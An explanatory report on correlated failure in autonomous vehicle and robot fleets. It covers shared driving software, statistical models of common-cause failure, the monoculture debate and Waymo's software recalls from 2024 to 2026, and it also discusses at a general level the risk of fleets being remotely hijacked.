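# Simultaneous failure and remote hijacking of autonomous vehicle and robot fleets

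## How thousands of vehicles come to share one driver

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with nobody at the wheel. Its automated driving system consists of cameras, an onboard computer and its software, and usually radar and laser scanners. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates the largest robotaxi service in the United States. The largest in China is Apollo Go, owned by the Chinese internet company Baidu. Tesla runs a much smaller service and also sells private cars that can steer and brake for themselves while the owner supervises. Many robots for homes, warehouses and factories work similarly, with sensors, a trained model and a wireless link to the company that made them.

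In this report, "fleet" means all the vehicles or robots that run one maker's or operator's software and take instructions from its servers, regardless of who owns them. A privately owned car is part of its maker's fleet if it gets its software from the maker.

A trained model called a policy controls each vehicle or robot by turning what the machine senses into what it does. In a car, the policy takes in camera images and laser readings and outputs steering, braking and acceleration. A company trains a policy once and copies it into every machine, so a fleet of 4,000 robotaxis has something close to a single driver. The cars' behavior varies because they meet different traffic and some carry older sensors, but two cars with the same equipment in the same situation will respond in nearly the same way, including by making the same mistakes.

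Human drivers make similar mistakes. They text, doze off and brake late in the rain, and many slide at once on an icy morning. But they did not get their habits from one copied program, so if a driver in Phoenix misreads a police officer's hand signals, drivers in Atlanta are no more likely to misread them. When Waymo's cars had trouble with such signals in November 2026, the resulting recall appeared to cover every car the company had, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Copying also helps with repairs, because engineers can write a correction once and give it to every car.

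### From training to the road

Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes much of how the company builds its driving software. Engineers start with one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, and adapt it to three jobs: driving, simulating traffic, and judging how well the driving went. The resulting "teacher" models are too big to run in a car, so engineers train a smaller "student" model to reproduce what the teacher does and run that in the car instead, a step called distillation.

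In a blog post of August 2026, Waymo (2026) described a separate AI-based safety system on board its cars that monitors every path the driving software proposes. Some competitors rely instead on a single "end-to-end" network that turns raw camera pixels into steering commands. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, criticised that approach in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), though Waymo has a commercial interest in the comparison. A second layer can catch the first one's errors, but if every car has the same two layers, a situation that both fail to handle in one car can cause the same failure in all of them.

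Companies then test the driving software, mostly in simulation. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) reports that Waymo's software covers billions of miles in virtual worlds. Baidu launched a simulator in November 2026 that can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, according to *Chinas Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026). Waymo's driver, its simulator and the system that evaluates its driving are all built from the same foundation model, so a gap in that model could appear in both the driver and its tests. This is an inference from the design, and no one has reported it happening. After testing, the company decides whether to release the software. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) announced a paper with the criteria Waymo uses for that decision.

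Engineers then pack the new model and the rest of the onboard software into one release and sign it. They use a secret key to compute a code from the file, and each car uses a matching public key to check the code before installing the release. A valid signature shows that the file came from the company and that nobody altered it on the way, but it doesn't show whether the software has faults.

The company sends the release to its machines over a wireless network, as an over-the-air update. The update comes from the back end, the company servers that send updates and commands to machines and collect their data. A cautious company updates a few vehicles first, and the rest once those have run without trouble. Each car downloads the file, installs it while parked, and restarts. From then on it sends back data about its driving, and the company uses some of that data to train the next version.

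### Support on the road

A robotaxi depends on its company all day, not only during software updates but also for things like maps. In April 2026 a Waymo drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, and the company filed a recall, the legal process by which a maker declares and remedies a safety defect, even when the remedy is only new software. Waymo had no permanent fix yet, so it updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its cars, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026). The company can therefore change where and when its cars drive without changing the driving policy.

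The vehicles also share dispatch servers, which match cars to riders and set the roads that the fleet may use. One decision at headquarters can therefore change what cars do in cities a thousand miles away. After California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, the company paused freeway rides in every market where it operates (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

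Driverless vehicles also share remote assistance staff, who advise them from a distance, usually without steering them. If a car's software cannot determine how to pass a blocked lane, the car sends its camera views to an agent, who might confirm that it may go round. Waymo's *Advice not control* reported that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 vehicles as of 17 February 2026, or one agent for roughly 43 cars. This ratio works only if few cars need help at the same time.

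About half of Waymo's remote assistance agents work in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo said in The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) that the agents work from four centres and that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents could move a stopped car. Waymo's staff can prompt a car to move at only 2 mph, while Tesla acknowledged that its staff occasionally drive cars directly at up to 10 mph, techyes reported.

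Those details came out because Edward Markey, a US senator, wrote to seven operators in February 2026: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The delay on the link between car and remote agent differed from company to company, but all seven claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. Markey's office doubted this, pointing to a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo. If cars do sometimes follow bad advice, a bad instruction from the remote centre could affect more than one of them.

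If the driving system cannot continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop. This is sensible for one car, but many cars stopping at once can block roads, as when Apollo Go vehicles stalled across Wuhan one evening in 2026 (Caixin Global, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026).

### What every machine in a fleet has in common

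A shared cause is one event or defect that makes many machines fail together. Its trace in the statistics is correlated failure: failures that occur together more often than independent chance would produce. Each thing that the machines of a fleet have in common could become a shared cause:

- Policy: if the model handles some situation badly, it does so in every car that meets the situation.
- Maps: a wrong entry misdirects every car that passes the spot, and a corrupt upload could affect whole cities.
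- Back end: when servers fail or send a wrong command, every machine that depends on them can stop or misbehave within the same few minutes.
- Credentials, the keys and passwords by which machines and servers recognise each other: a thief with the right ones can pose as the company to the entire fleet.
- Mobile network: an outage cuts off all the cars in an area from their servers and from human help.
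- Remote staff: a surge of requests, a power cut at a centre or one wrong procedure touches all the cars that those staff look after.
- Hardware: a bad batch of sensors or a flaw in a chip goes into every machine off the same line.

The hardware on that list is about to become more uniform. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that Toyota will build electric cars with Waymo's sensors and computers fitted on the assembly line instead of added afterwards. In an interview in 刘 (2026), *奥斯汀全域解锁无人Robotaxi服务！特斯拉官宣落地背后*, Wang Haojun, finance chief of the Chinese robotaxi company Pony.ai, counted charging, maintenance, parking, network data, ground crews and remote staff among a fleet's running costs. A fleet also depends on most of these, so the list could be longer. For example, a fire at a charging depot could stop a good part of one city's service.

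These causes act at very different speeds. A defect in the policy is present in every car but causes a failure only when a car meets the situation that triggers it, so failures are scattered across weeks and cities, and each one can look like an isolated accident. A server failure or a lost network affects every car in the same minute. Only this kind of failure fills a street with stopped cars, but a policy defect can do more harm in total if nobody notices the pattern.

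### What a remote command can do

Most of the shared causes listed above are faults, but an intruder with stolen credentials could use the same channels deliberately. In a remote compromise, an outsider gains the power to command a machine without touching it. How useful that power is depends on the machine.

Remote access gives the most control over a driverless taxi. The company's own commands can send the car to an address, keep it off certain roads or stop it, and an update can replace its driving software. No one on board is ready to take the wheel, and often the car is empty. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger.

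Privately owned connected cars with driver assistance still have a person at the wheel and pedals. Ordinary remote commands to these cars do little more than unlock the doors, locate the car, warm it up and, on some models, start the engine. Updates can do more, because on many cars they can change the software that helps to steer and brake. There are also far more of these cars than robotaxis, so even limited control over each one might have a large combined effect. The two groups are not entirely separate. Tesla uses its Model Y both as a private car and as a robotaxi, and Toyota and Waymo plan to use data from robotaxi operations to develop driver assistance for private cars, as Walford reported.

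Robots vary most in what a remote command can make them do. A command to a robot vacuum can move a machine weighing a few kilograms across the floor, and perhaps switch on a camera inside someone's home. A humanoid robot, which has arms, legs and roughly the build of a person, can lift things, open doors and fall on people. Robots also often work close to one another, which matters if a flaw is wormable, meaning that one infected machine can infect the next without human help. The infection can then spread through a fleet even if the company's servers stay secure.

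### How large the fleets are

Operators seldom publish the size of their fleets. The best counts of Waymo's come from recall filings, which state how many vehicles they cover. Waymo confirmed passing 2,000 vehicles in September 2025 and gave a round figure of 3,000 in February 2026. The flood recall later put its US fleet at 3,791, as The Next Web noted. Baidu usually reports distance and cities instead. Its latest results, covered in *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), include a doubling of Apollo Go's Dubai fleet but no total.

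Tesla's robotaxi numbers depend heavily on what one counts. 刘's report found that in June 2026 Texas had 42 registered Tesla robotaxis and 577 of Waymo's, and that fewer than half of the 42 were running without a supervisor. *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026) counted only cars active in one city during one week. Tesla's unsupervised mileage has risen fast from 380,000 miles in late July, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

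| Fleet | Latest figure | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 4,488 vehicles | November 2026 | Rivers |
| Waymo | more than 500,000 trips a week | November 2026 | Popa |
| Waymo, California only | 1,528,823 rides in the month | September 2026 | Hubbard |
| Apollo Go | about 34 million km in the quarter | July to September 2026 | 杨 |
| Apollo Go | 30 cities | October 2026 | 杨 |
| Apollo Go, Wuhan only | more than 1,000 vehicles | late 2024 | Caixin Global |
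| Tesla, unsupervised | about 20 vehicles | June 2026 | 刘 |
| Tesla, Austin only | 8 vehicles active in a week | September 2026 | Lambert |
| Tesla, unsupervised | more than 1 million miles in total | September 2026 | James |

Robot makers tend to report how many machines they have sold, and some of those are not in use, but the sales figures still give a rough sense of scale. iRobot, the American company behind the Roomba vacuum, has sold tens of millions of robots since 2002. Unitree and AgiBot, the leading Chinese makers of humanoids, each shipped thousands in 2025.

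Robotaxi fleets are expected to grow quickly. Waymo plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It reportedly also wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*), but that target looks doubtful because, based on the November count, Waymo would have to add about 3,500 cars in about six weeks. Morgan Stanley has estimated that China's robotaxi fleet could reach a million vehicles by 2035.

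Waymo's cars are concentrated in a few cities. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's count of the cars in each metropolitan area at the start of September 2026. San Francisco had more than 1,200, Los Angeles more than 900, Phoenix more than 500 and Austin more than 300, while several newer markets had only dozens. San Francisco and Los Angeles together had about half of Waymo's cars at the time.

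## The argument that the risk is contained, and the arithmetic of shared failure

A robotaxi can hit only what is in its way, and a household robot can fall only on someone in the same room. From there it is a short step to thinking that the risk stays local however many machines there are. The strongest version of this thought, the containment argument, has six steps, and the last is the conclusion:

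1. One machine can harm only what it can reach.
2. Machines fail independently of one another.
3. A machine that fails comes to a safe stop.
4. The operator corrects faults before they do much harm.
5. No outsider can command many machines at once.
6. So no single event involving these machines reaches the scale of a catastrophe, which some AI laws define by a number of deaths or a sum of damage.

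Nobody appears to have published all six steps together, so this version of the argument is a reconstruction. Its parts come from AI regulation, reliability engineering and operators' descriptions of their own safeguards.

### Where the parts come from

The idea that driving software belongs in a lower tier of risk fits with rules that apply to AI models above a certain amount of training compute, the number of operations a computer performs to train the model. The EU's AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend such thresholds as a first filter for general-purpose models that might cause large-scale harm. They call compute a crude proxy for risk, accept that some high-compute models "may pose minimal concerns", and want separate rules for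 risks that come from how people use a model. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) similarly argues that compute rules work best when the danger comes from a few very large general models, and that dangerous specialised models need other policies.

This approach leaves driving software mainly to road-safety rules. That may well be right, but it doesn't settle how much harm a whole fleet could do.

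The assumption that failures are independent comes from engineers, who usually make it for convenience. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how many test miles would show that a self-driving car is safe enough. They assumed that every mile carried the same small chance of a crash, regardless of what happened on other miles. They acknowledged that this might not hold, but thought it an acceptable approximation in many practical cases. Their paper also contains the best argument for the safe stop, which is that a car can carry a simple safety subsystem whose only job is to bring it to a halt. Such a subsystem might need no machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods.

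For the other two steps, defenders can cite existing practice. Waymo changed its maps and weather limits after the San Antonio flood, before it had a permanent fix, and a car that checks signatures will reject an update without a valid one. The defenders' argument requires only that failures of many machines at once be very rare or small, not that any safeguard be perfect.

The argument that the risk is contained depends mostly on the assumption that cars fail independently. Limiting the harm one car can do limits the harm a fleet can do only if something prevents thousands of cars from failing around the same time. The safe stop also depends on independence, because a stopped car is fairly harmless only while the traffic around it can still move.

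There are good reasons to doubt that failures are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, point out that a sudden change in driving conditions could cause an autonomous vehicle to make a series of mistakes, and that the inputs that make a program fail tend to cluster. Assuming independence can therefore make a reliability claim too optimistic, though they also found cases where the assumption was harmless. They modelled successive runs of one system, but failures could also be correlated across a fleet when cars with the same software drive on the same wet road.

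### How correlation changes the count

Take a fleet of N machines, each with probability p of failing on a given day. "Failing" can mean a crash or a stall, as long as the count sticks to one meaning. The average number of failures a day is Np, whether or not the failures have anything to do with one another. Only the spread around that average changes. Its variance is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

where r is the correlation between any two machines. It is 0 if the failure of one makes the failure of another no more likely, and 1 if they always fail together. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is roughly how far the count on a typical day lies from the average, although a few extreme days can inflate it.

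The formula adds p(1 − p) for each machine and rp(1 − p) for each ordered pair of machines. A fleet of 4,000 has about 16 million such pairs, so a correlation too small to detect between two cars can still add substantially to the variance. At r = 0.00025, the pairs contribute as much variance as the individual machines do.

*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear plants, helps explain where r would come from. It distinguishes the cause of a failure from the coupling factor that lets that cause reach several components. In a robotaxi fleet, the coupling factors include the shared policy, maps and servers.

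The simplest way to quantify this is the beta-factor model, which the international safety standard IEC 61508 suggests for such failures. It attributes a fraction b of each machine's failure probability to a cause that hits every machine at once, and the remaining 1 − b to the machine's own faults. When failures are rare, r is almost equal to b.

Suppose N = 4,000, a little below Waymo's latest count, with p = 0.001 a day and b = 0.1. The last two numbers are illustrative, since no operator has published real ones. The shared cause occurs with probability bp = 0.0001 a day, or about once in 27 years, and then all 4,000 machines fail. On all other days, the machines' own faults produce an average of about 3.6 failures. The long-run average is about 4 a day, the same as in a fleet with no shared cause, but the standard deviation rises from about 2 to about 40.

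Without the shared cause, 100 failures in one day would practically never happen. The probability is around 1 in 10^100.

Most real causes would hit only part of a fleet, such as one city or one software version. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) lists the models engineers use for this, including the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock gives each component some chance of failing instead of disabling them all. If the shared cause in the example disables a quarter of the fleet each time, it has to strike four times as often to account for the same share of failures.

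| Fleet of 4,000, p = 0.001 a day | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | A rare bad day |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cause | 4 | 2 | 12 or more failures, about once in 3 years |
| Shared cause hits every machine | 4 | 40 | 4,000 failures, about once in 27 years |
| Shared cause hits a quarter | 4 | 20 | about 1,000 failures, about once in 7 years |

A good record is weak evidence that a fleet has no shared cause of failure. The fleet in the second row has about a 70% chance of running for ten years without its shared failure, and during those years its daily counts would look normal. The difference in day-to-day variation between the two kinds of fleet also grows with fleet size. At 20,000 vehicles, the size Waymo plans for the end of 2027, the standard deviation of the daily count would be about 4.5 without a shared cause and about 200 with one.

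### Programs written separately still fail together

If the trouble is that every machine runs the same program, one remedy is to have several teams write the program separately. Engineers proposed this in the 1970s and called it N-version programming. Several versions run side by side, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. This works well only if the versions make different mistakes.

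In the best-known test of that assumption, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further test cases and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

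Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, two or more programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would imply about 126 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in more than one program. Some of these were mistakes that are easy to make on a hard problem. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is fine in theory but goes wrong when the computer rounds numbers. Others overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher can't explain the pattern.

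The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students who wrote them had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson themselves said that the result might not extend to other applications. Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of the method, and former students of his argued that independence could hold under best-practice development. Knight and Leveson replied that such conjectures need evidence of their own. That evidence may be unobtainable where it matters most, for software that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for such software.

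For vehicles, this suggests that two companies' driving systems would fail together more often than if their failures were independent, though presumably less often than two copies of the same system. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions cheap, which makes the old idea of N-version programming somewhat more practical. But if one language model writes all the versions, they may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

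### The monoculture argument

Security researchers raised a similar worry about deliberate attacks. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a danger. Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States, and worms such as Slammer spread fast because the next computer was very likely to be running the same software. They compared this to a farmer planting a single crop. The report's publisher was a trade association that had spoken against Microsoft in antitrust cases, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that.

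Spare machines protect a fleet against random faults, but if one attack can reach all of them, only a different kind of machine helps. A robotaxi company with 500 reserve cars can replace 500 cars that have flat tyres, but an attack on the fleet's software could disable the reserve cars too, because they run the same software.

Schneier, who co-wrote the report, still thought monoculture dangerous in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), but found three flaws in the argument against it. First, computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, settings and updates, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Second, variety requires money and expertise, and one system run by experts can be safer than two run by amateurs. Third, two systems are little better than one, since diversity in biology means hundreds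 of varieties or millions of genomes.

The first of these objections is the weakest when applied to robotaxis. Office computers differ because thousands of different people look after them, whereas one company sets up every car in its fleet. The point about expertise is probably stronger for a robotaxi company, which can afford a specialist security team for its one system.

If the 4,000 cars in the example were split between two unrelated driving systems, each with its own shared cause of failure, the worst likely day would take out 2,000 cars instead of 4,000, but such days would come about every 14 years instead of every 27. Both halves would almost never fail on the same day if the systems really were unrelated, but the 1986 experiment is a reason to be wary of assuming that they are.

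Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, were more critical of the argument against monocultures, saying it "oversimplifies and misleads". They favored keeping the monoculture and adding automated diversity, in which software gives each copy small internal differences, such as a different memory layout, so that an attack built for one copy fails on the next. That could help protect a fleet against some intruders, but it would not help if the driving policy misreads a flooded road, because every copy would still have learned the same policy.

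### Why a bigger fleet doesn't dilute a common shock

An insurer with thousands of customers usually needn't worry much about house fires, because good and bad luck average out across the houses. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee proved a theorem about when this averaging fails. Their paper is mainly about AI agents in finance, which are programs that act on someone's behalf, but they state the theorem for any fleet.

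They write the harm from agent k as L = aJ + ξ. The last term, ξ, is the agent's own bad luck, independent of everyone else's, with mean μ. J is a common shock: it has size M with probability q and is otherwise zero, and a measures how exposed the agent is to it. The theorem concerns expected shortfall, which is the average harm over the worst days only, say the worst 1 in 1,000. Write t for that fraction. If the average exposure is 1 and q is no larger than t, then as the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

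Mq/t + μ

Without a common shock, it approaches μ, the ordinary average. The extra term doesn't depend on fleet size, so adding machines cannot shrink it.

In the robotaxi example, q = 0.0001, t = 0.001, and each failed car counts as one unit of harm. On the worst 1 day in 1,000, about 10% of the fleet fails on average, or about 400 of 4,000 cars. Without the shared cause, about 12 cars fail, and the share of the fleet that fails drops toward 0.1% as the fleet grows.

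In the proof, the independent failures of individual machines average out as the fleet grows, by the law of large numbers, but the common term remains because every machine shares it. Credit-risk modellers have used the same reasoning about recessions for decades. The theorem assumes that a common shock exists, so it can't show that any actual fleet has one. It does show that a fleet with one can't remove the risk by growing. Nagaraj and Lee describe their own numbers as illustrative.

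They count a bad software update as a common shock of this kind, but treat an attack differently because an update goes wrong at a random moment, while an attacker chooses the moment and the target. A large uniform fleet therefore attracts more effort from attackers if it is about as hard to break into as a small one. The example's "once in 27 years" cannot be used to estimate the risk of hijacking. An intruder can also interfere with the safe stop or delay the operator's correction, in which case several steps of the containment argument fail together.

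Nagaraj and Lee also model compromise that spreads from one agent to the next. An outbreak dies out if each compromised agent infects fewer than one other on average. Above that threshold, a single infection can reach a large part of the fleet, about 58% if each agent infects 1.5 others on average. Dividing the fleet into ten isolated groups cuts that to about 6%, provided the intruder gets into only one group. Isolation does not reduce the harm from a shock that hits all ten groups from outside.

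### One fix for every machine

The best reply is that a shared system also lets one correction repair every car. The system learns from every car's mistakes, so p should fall over time, along with the number of people who get hurt.

Suppose sharing halves the failure probability in the example, from 0.001 to 0.0005 a day, and b stays at 0.1. The shared fleet would average 2 failures a day, compared with 4 for 4,000 machines that have nothing in common and keep the old rate. Over 27 years it would have about 20,000 failures instead of about 40,000, even after counting the chance of a day on which every machine fails, which would now come about once in 55 years. Such a day would still bring 4,000 failures, while the worst day likely among the unconnected machines in the same period would bring fewer than 20.

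Which fleet is safer depends on whether the total harm is just the sum of the harm from each failure. If each failure is a minor crash that hurts one person, 4,000 in a day are not obviously worse than 4,000 spread over several years, and the shared fleet is clearly safer. But if each failure is a car stopped across a lane, two a day are only a nuisance, while 4,000 at once can block the streets that tow trucks and ambulances need.

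Updating a few cars first limits how many cars a faulty fix can reach, but it leaves the rest with the old fault for longer.

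## Waymo's recalls, 2024 to 2026: the same fault in every car

Waymo filed at least eight recalls of its driving software between February 2024 and November 2026, and no car had to go to a workshop for any of them. Each filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, gives the number of vehicles covered, the share with the defect, and the remedy. Waymo owns its cars and knows which software each one runs, so it can count the vehicles covered exactly and has no other owners or dealers to notify.

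In its filings from May 2025 to June 2026, Waymo reported that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. When every car runs the same software release, a defect in one is almost always in all of them. The recalls have therefore grown with the fleet, from 444 cars in the first to 4,488 in the latest two.

### Low-speed collisions and school buses

The first recall followed two collisions in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out across two lanes. A Waymo misjudged where the pickup was heading and hit it. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. No one was injured. The recall, filed in February 2024, covered software released before 20 December 2023, according to Recall Checker's *Waymo LLC Recalls*. Waymo had updated all 444 cars by 12 January, a month before it filed.

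In May 2024 an empty Waymo was pulling over in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole at about 8 mph. The software had rated the pole as likely to do little damage, and the map didn't mark the edge of the drivable alley. Waymo recalled 672 cars that June and changed the software and the maps.

The next defect lasted much longer. NHTSA asked Waymo in May 2024 about seven collisions with chains and gates, the earliest in December 2022, and Waymo later told the agency about nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 cars, says that a software release of 7 November 2024 "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The release reached the whole fleet on 26 December 2024, and Waymo filed the recall more than four months later.

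An update in August 2025 caused the fourth defect. It changed how Waymo's software predicts what other road users intend to do. A long-standing feature uses those predictions to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The feature had been harmless before the update, but with the new predictions, a car waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

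Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to 22 September 2025, about a week after the release had spread widely through the fleet. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, a Waymo in Atlanta failed to stay stopped for a school bus that same day, and a media report about it led NHTSA to open an investigation. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and sent out a correction between 5 and 17 November, outside the normal release schedule. By then police and school authorities had issued 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect. There were no collisions. Before deciding to recall the 3,067 cars, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally.

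### Floods, freeways and police officers

An empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio on 20 April 2026. Its sensors detected the water, and it slowed but didn't stop. Waymo restricted its whole fleet the same day. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars of two hardware generations, so the newer hardware didn't prevent the fault. In May NHTSA replied, in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), that Waymo still had to describe a final remedy.

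The freeway recall of June 2026 followed two groups of incidents. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction on 18 May. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards than to staying out of the zone. The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo cars that could use freeways without a driver.

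Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November 2026, each apparently covering all 4,488 of its cars. One again concerned closed freeway lanes. Rivers found eight incidents listed between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. The other concerned police hand signals and came after a collision in which a Waymo had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished correcting that defect on 6 November, before it filed, but had no final remedy for the freeway defect.

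| Recall | Cars | First listed incident | Injuries | Days to interim limits | Days until every car had the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towed vehicles, February 2024 | 444 | 11 December 2023 | none | – | 32 |
| Utility poles, June 2024 | 672 | 21 May 2024 | none | – | about 20 |
| Gates and chains, May 2025 | 1,212 | 4 December 2022 | none | – | 753 |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | none | – | 56 |
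| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | none listed | 0 | pending when filed |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | none listed | 9 or more | 79 |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | October 2026 | none | up to 41 in California | pending |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | not reported | not reported | – | done 6 November 2026 |

Waymo acted fastest when it restricted where the cars could drive, which it can do for the whole fleet in an afternoon. New software took weeks at best, because engineers had to find the cause, write a correction, test it and release it in stages. Fixing the collisions with gates and chains took two years, perhaps because they were minor and rare enough for Waymo to address over several releases.

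### Why the whole fleet didn't fail

When 3,067 cars are recalled for a shared defect, each car fails only when it encounters a scene that triggers the defect. A simultaneous failure would require many cars to encounter such a scene at about the same time.

Most of these defects had rare triggers. The school-bus citations covered 51 days, from 25 September to 14 November. If all 3,067 cars were on the road every day, each car would have averaged one citation about every 13,000 days, or roughly 35 years. The rate of illegal passes was certainly higher, since many go unrecorded, but on a typical day nearly every car with the defect drove normally.

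The triggers were also unconnected, since a stopped school bus in Atlanta is unrelated to one in Austin. This partly supports the containment argument. Its second step, that machines fail independently, is wrong for the defect, which every car shares, but can be roughly right for the incidents if the scenes that trigger them are independent.

Waymo's cars can fail one after another when they meet the same hazard. In the crashes behind the first recall, two cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup within minutes of each other because both came up behind the same tow truck. On 5 November 2026, three Waymos entered the same construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. All three had the same software, so once one had driven in, the next was likely to do so too.

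The clustering is clearer in the spring figures, where 12 of the 13 incursions that Waymo listed for April and May 2026 happened on two days. If 13 incursions fell at random across the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, the chance that any day would have seven or more would be about one in two million. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of that time, which raises the chance somewhat, and it may not have listed every incursion, but coincidence is still a very poor explanation.

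Human drivers also follow one another into badly marked closures, and none of these sources compares how many people made the same mistake at the same cones. Still, few cars were involved each time. Even the seven on 18 May were only about 1 in 550 of the cars in that recall. The number depended mainly on how many Waymos passed before the closure ended or somebody noticed, and so on the size of the fleet. With 20,000 cars spread over the same roads in the same way, around 36 might enter a closure like that of 18 May.

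A construction closure affects one stretch of road, but a blackout or heavy storm can affect many cars at once. In December 2025, a blackout darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Only one car drove into deep water on the day of the San Antonio flood, but every Waymo in a flooded city would have had the same defect.

### Did the fixes work?

The fourth step of the containment argument is that the operator corrects faults before they do much harm. Waymo's faults did little harm, but it is less clear whether the company corrected them.

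Austin's school district reported at least five school bus incidents after the software fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new software, since the release took 12 days to reach the whole fleet. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether an earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymos. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents the agency knew of happened after Waymo finished the fix, so the 12-day release can't explain those.

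This is weaker evidence against the fix than it seems. The faulty software had been on the road for only about two months when Waymo completed the fix, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after that. If the fix had done nothing, about 85% of the incidents would have come after it, even without counting the fleet's growth. NHTSA hasn't published the total, so the "most" in the headline of Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) could mean 51% or 95%.

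Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). This is encouraging, but it also makes the November fix look less effective. If the incidents stopped in March too, then most of them happened in the roughly four months after the fix, at no less than about half the earlier monthly rate. Much of the improvement would then be due to some later change. The incidents after the fix may also have had a different cause from the one Waymo corrected, a possibility NHTSA is investigating.

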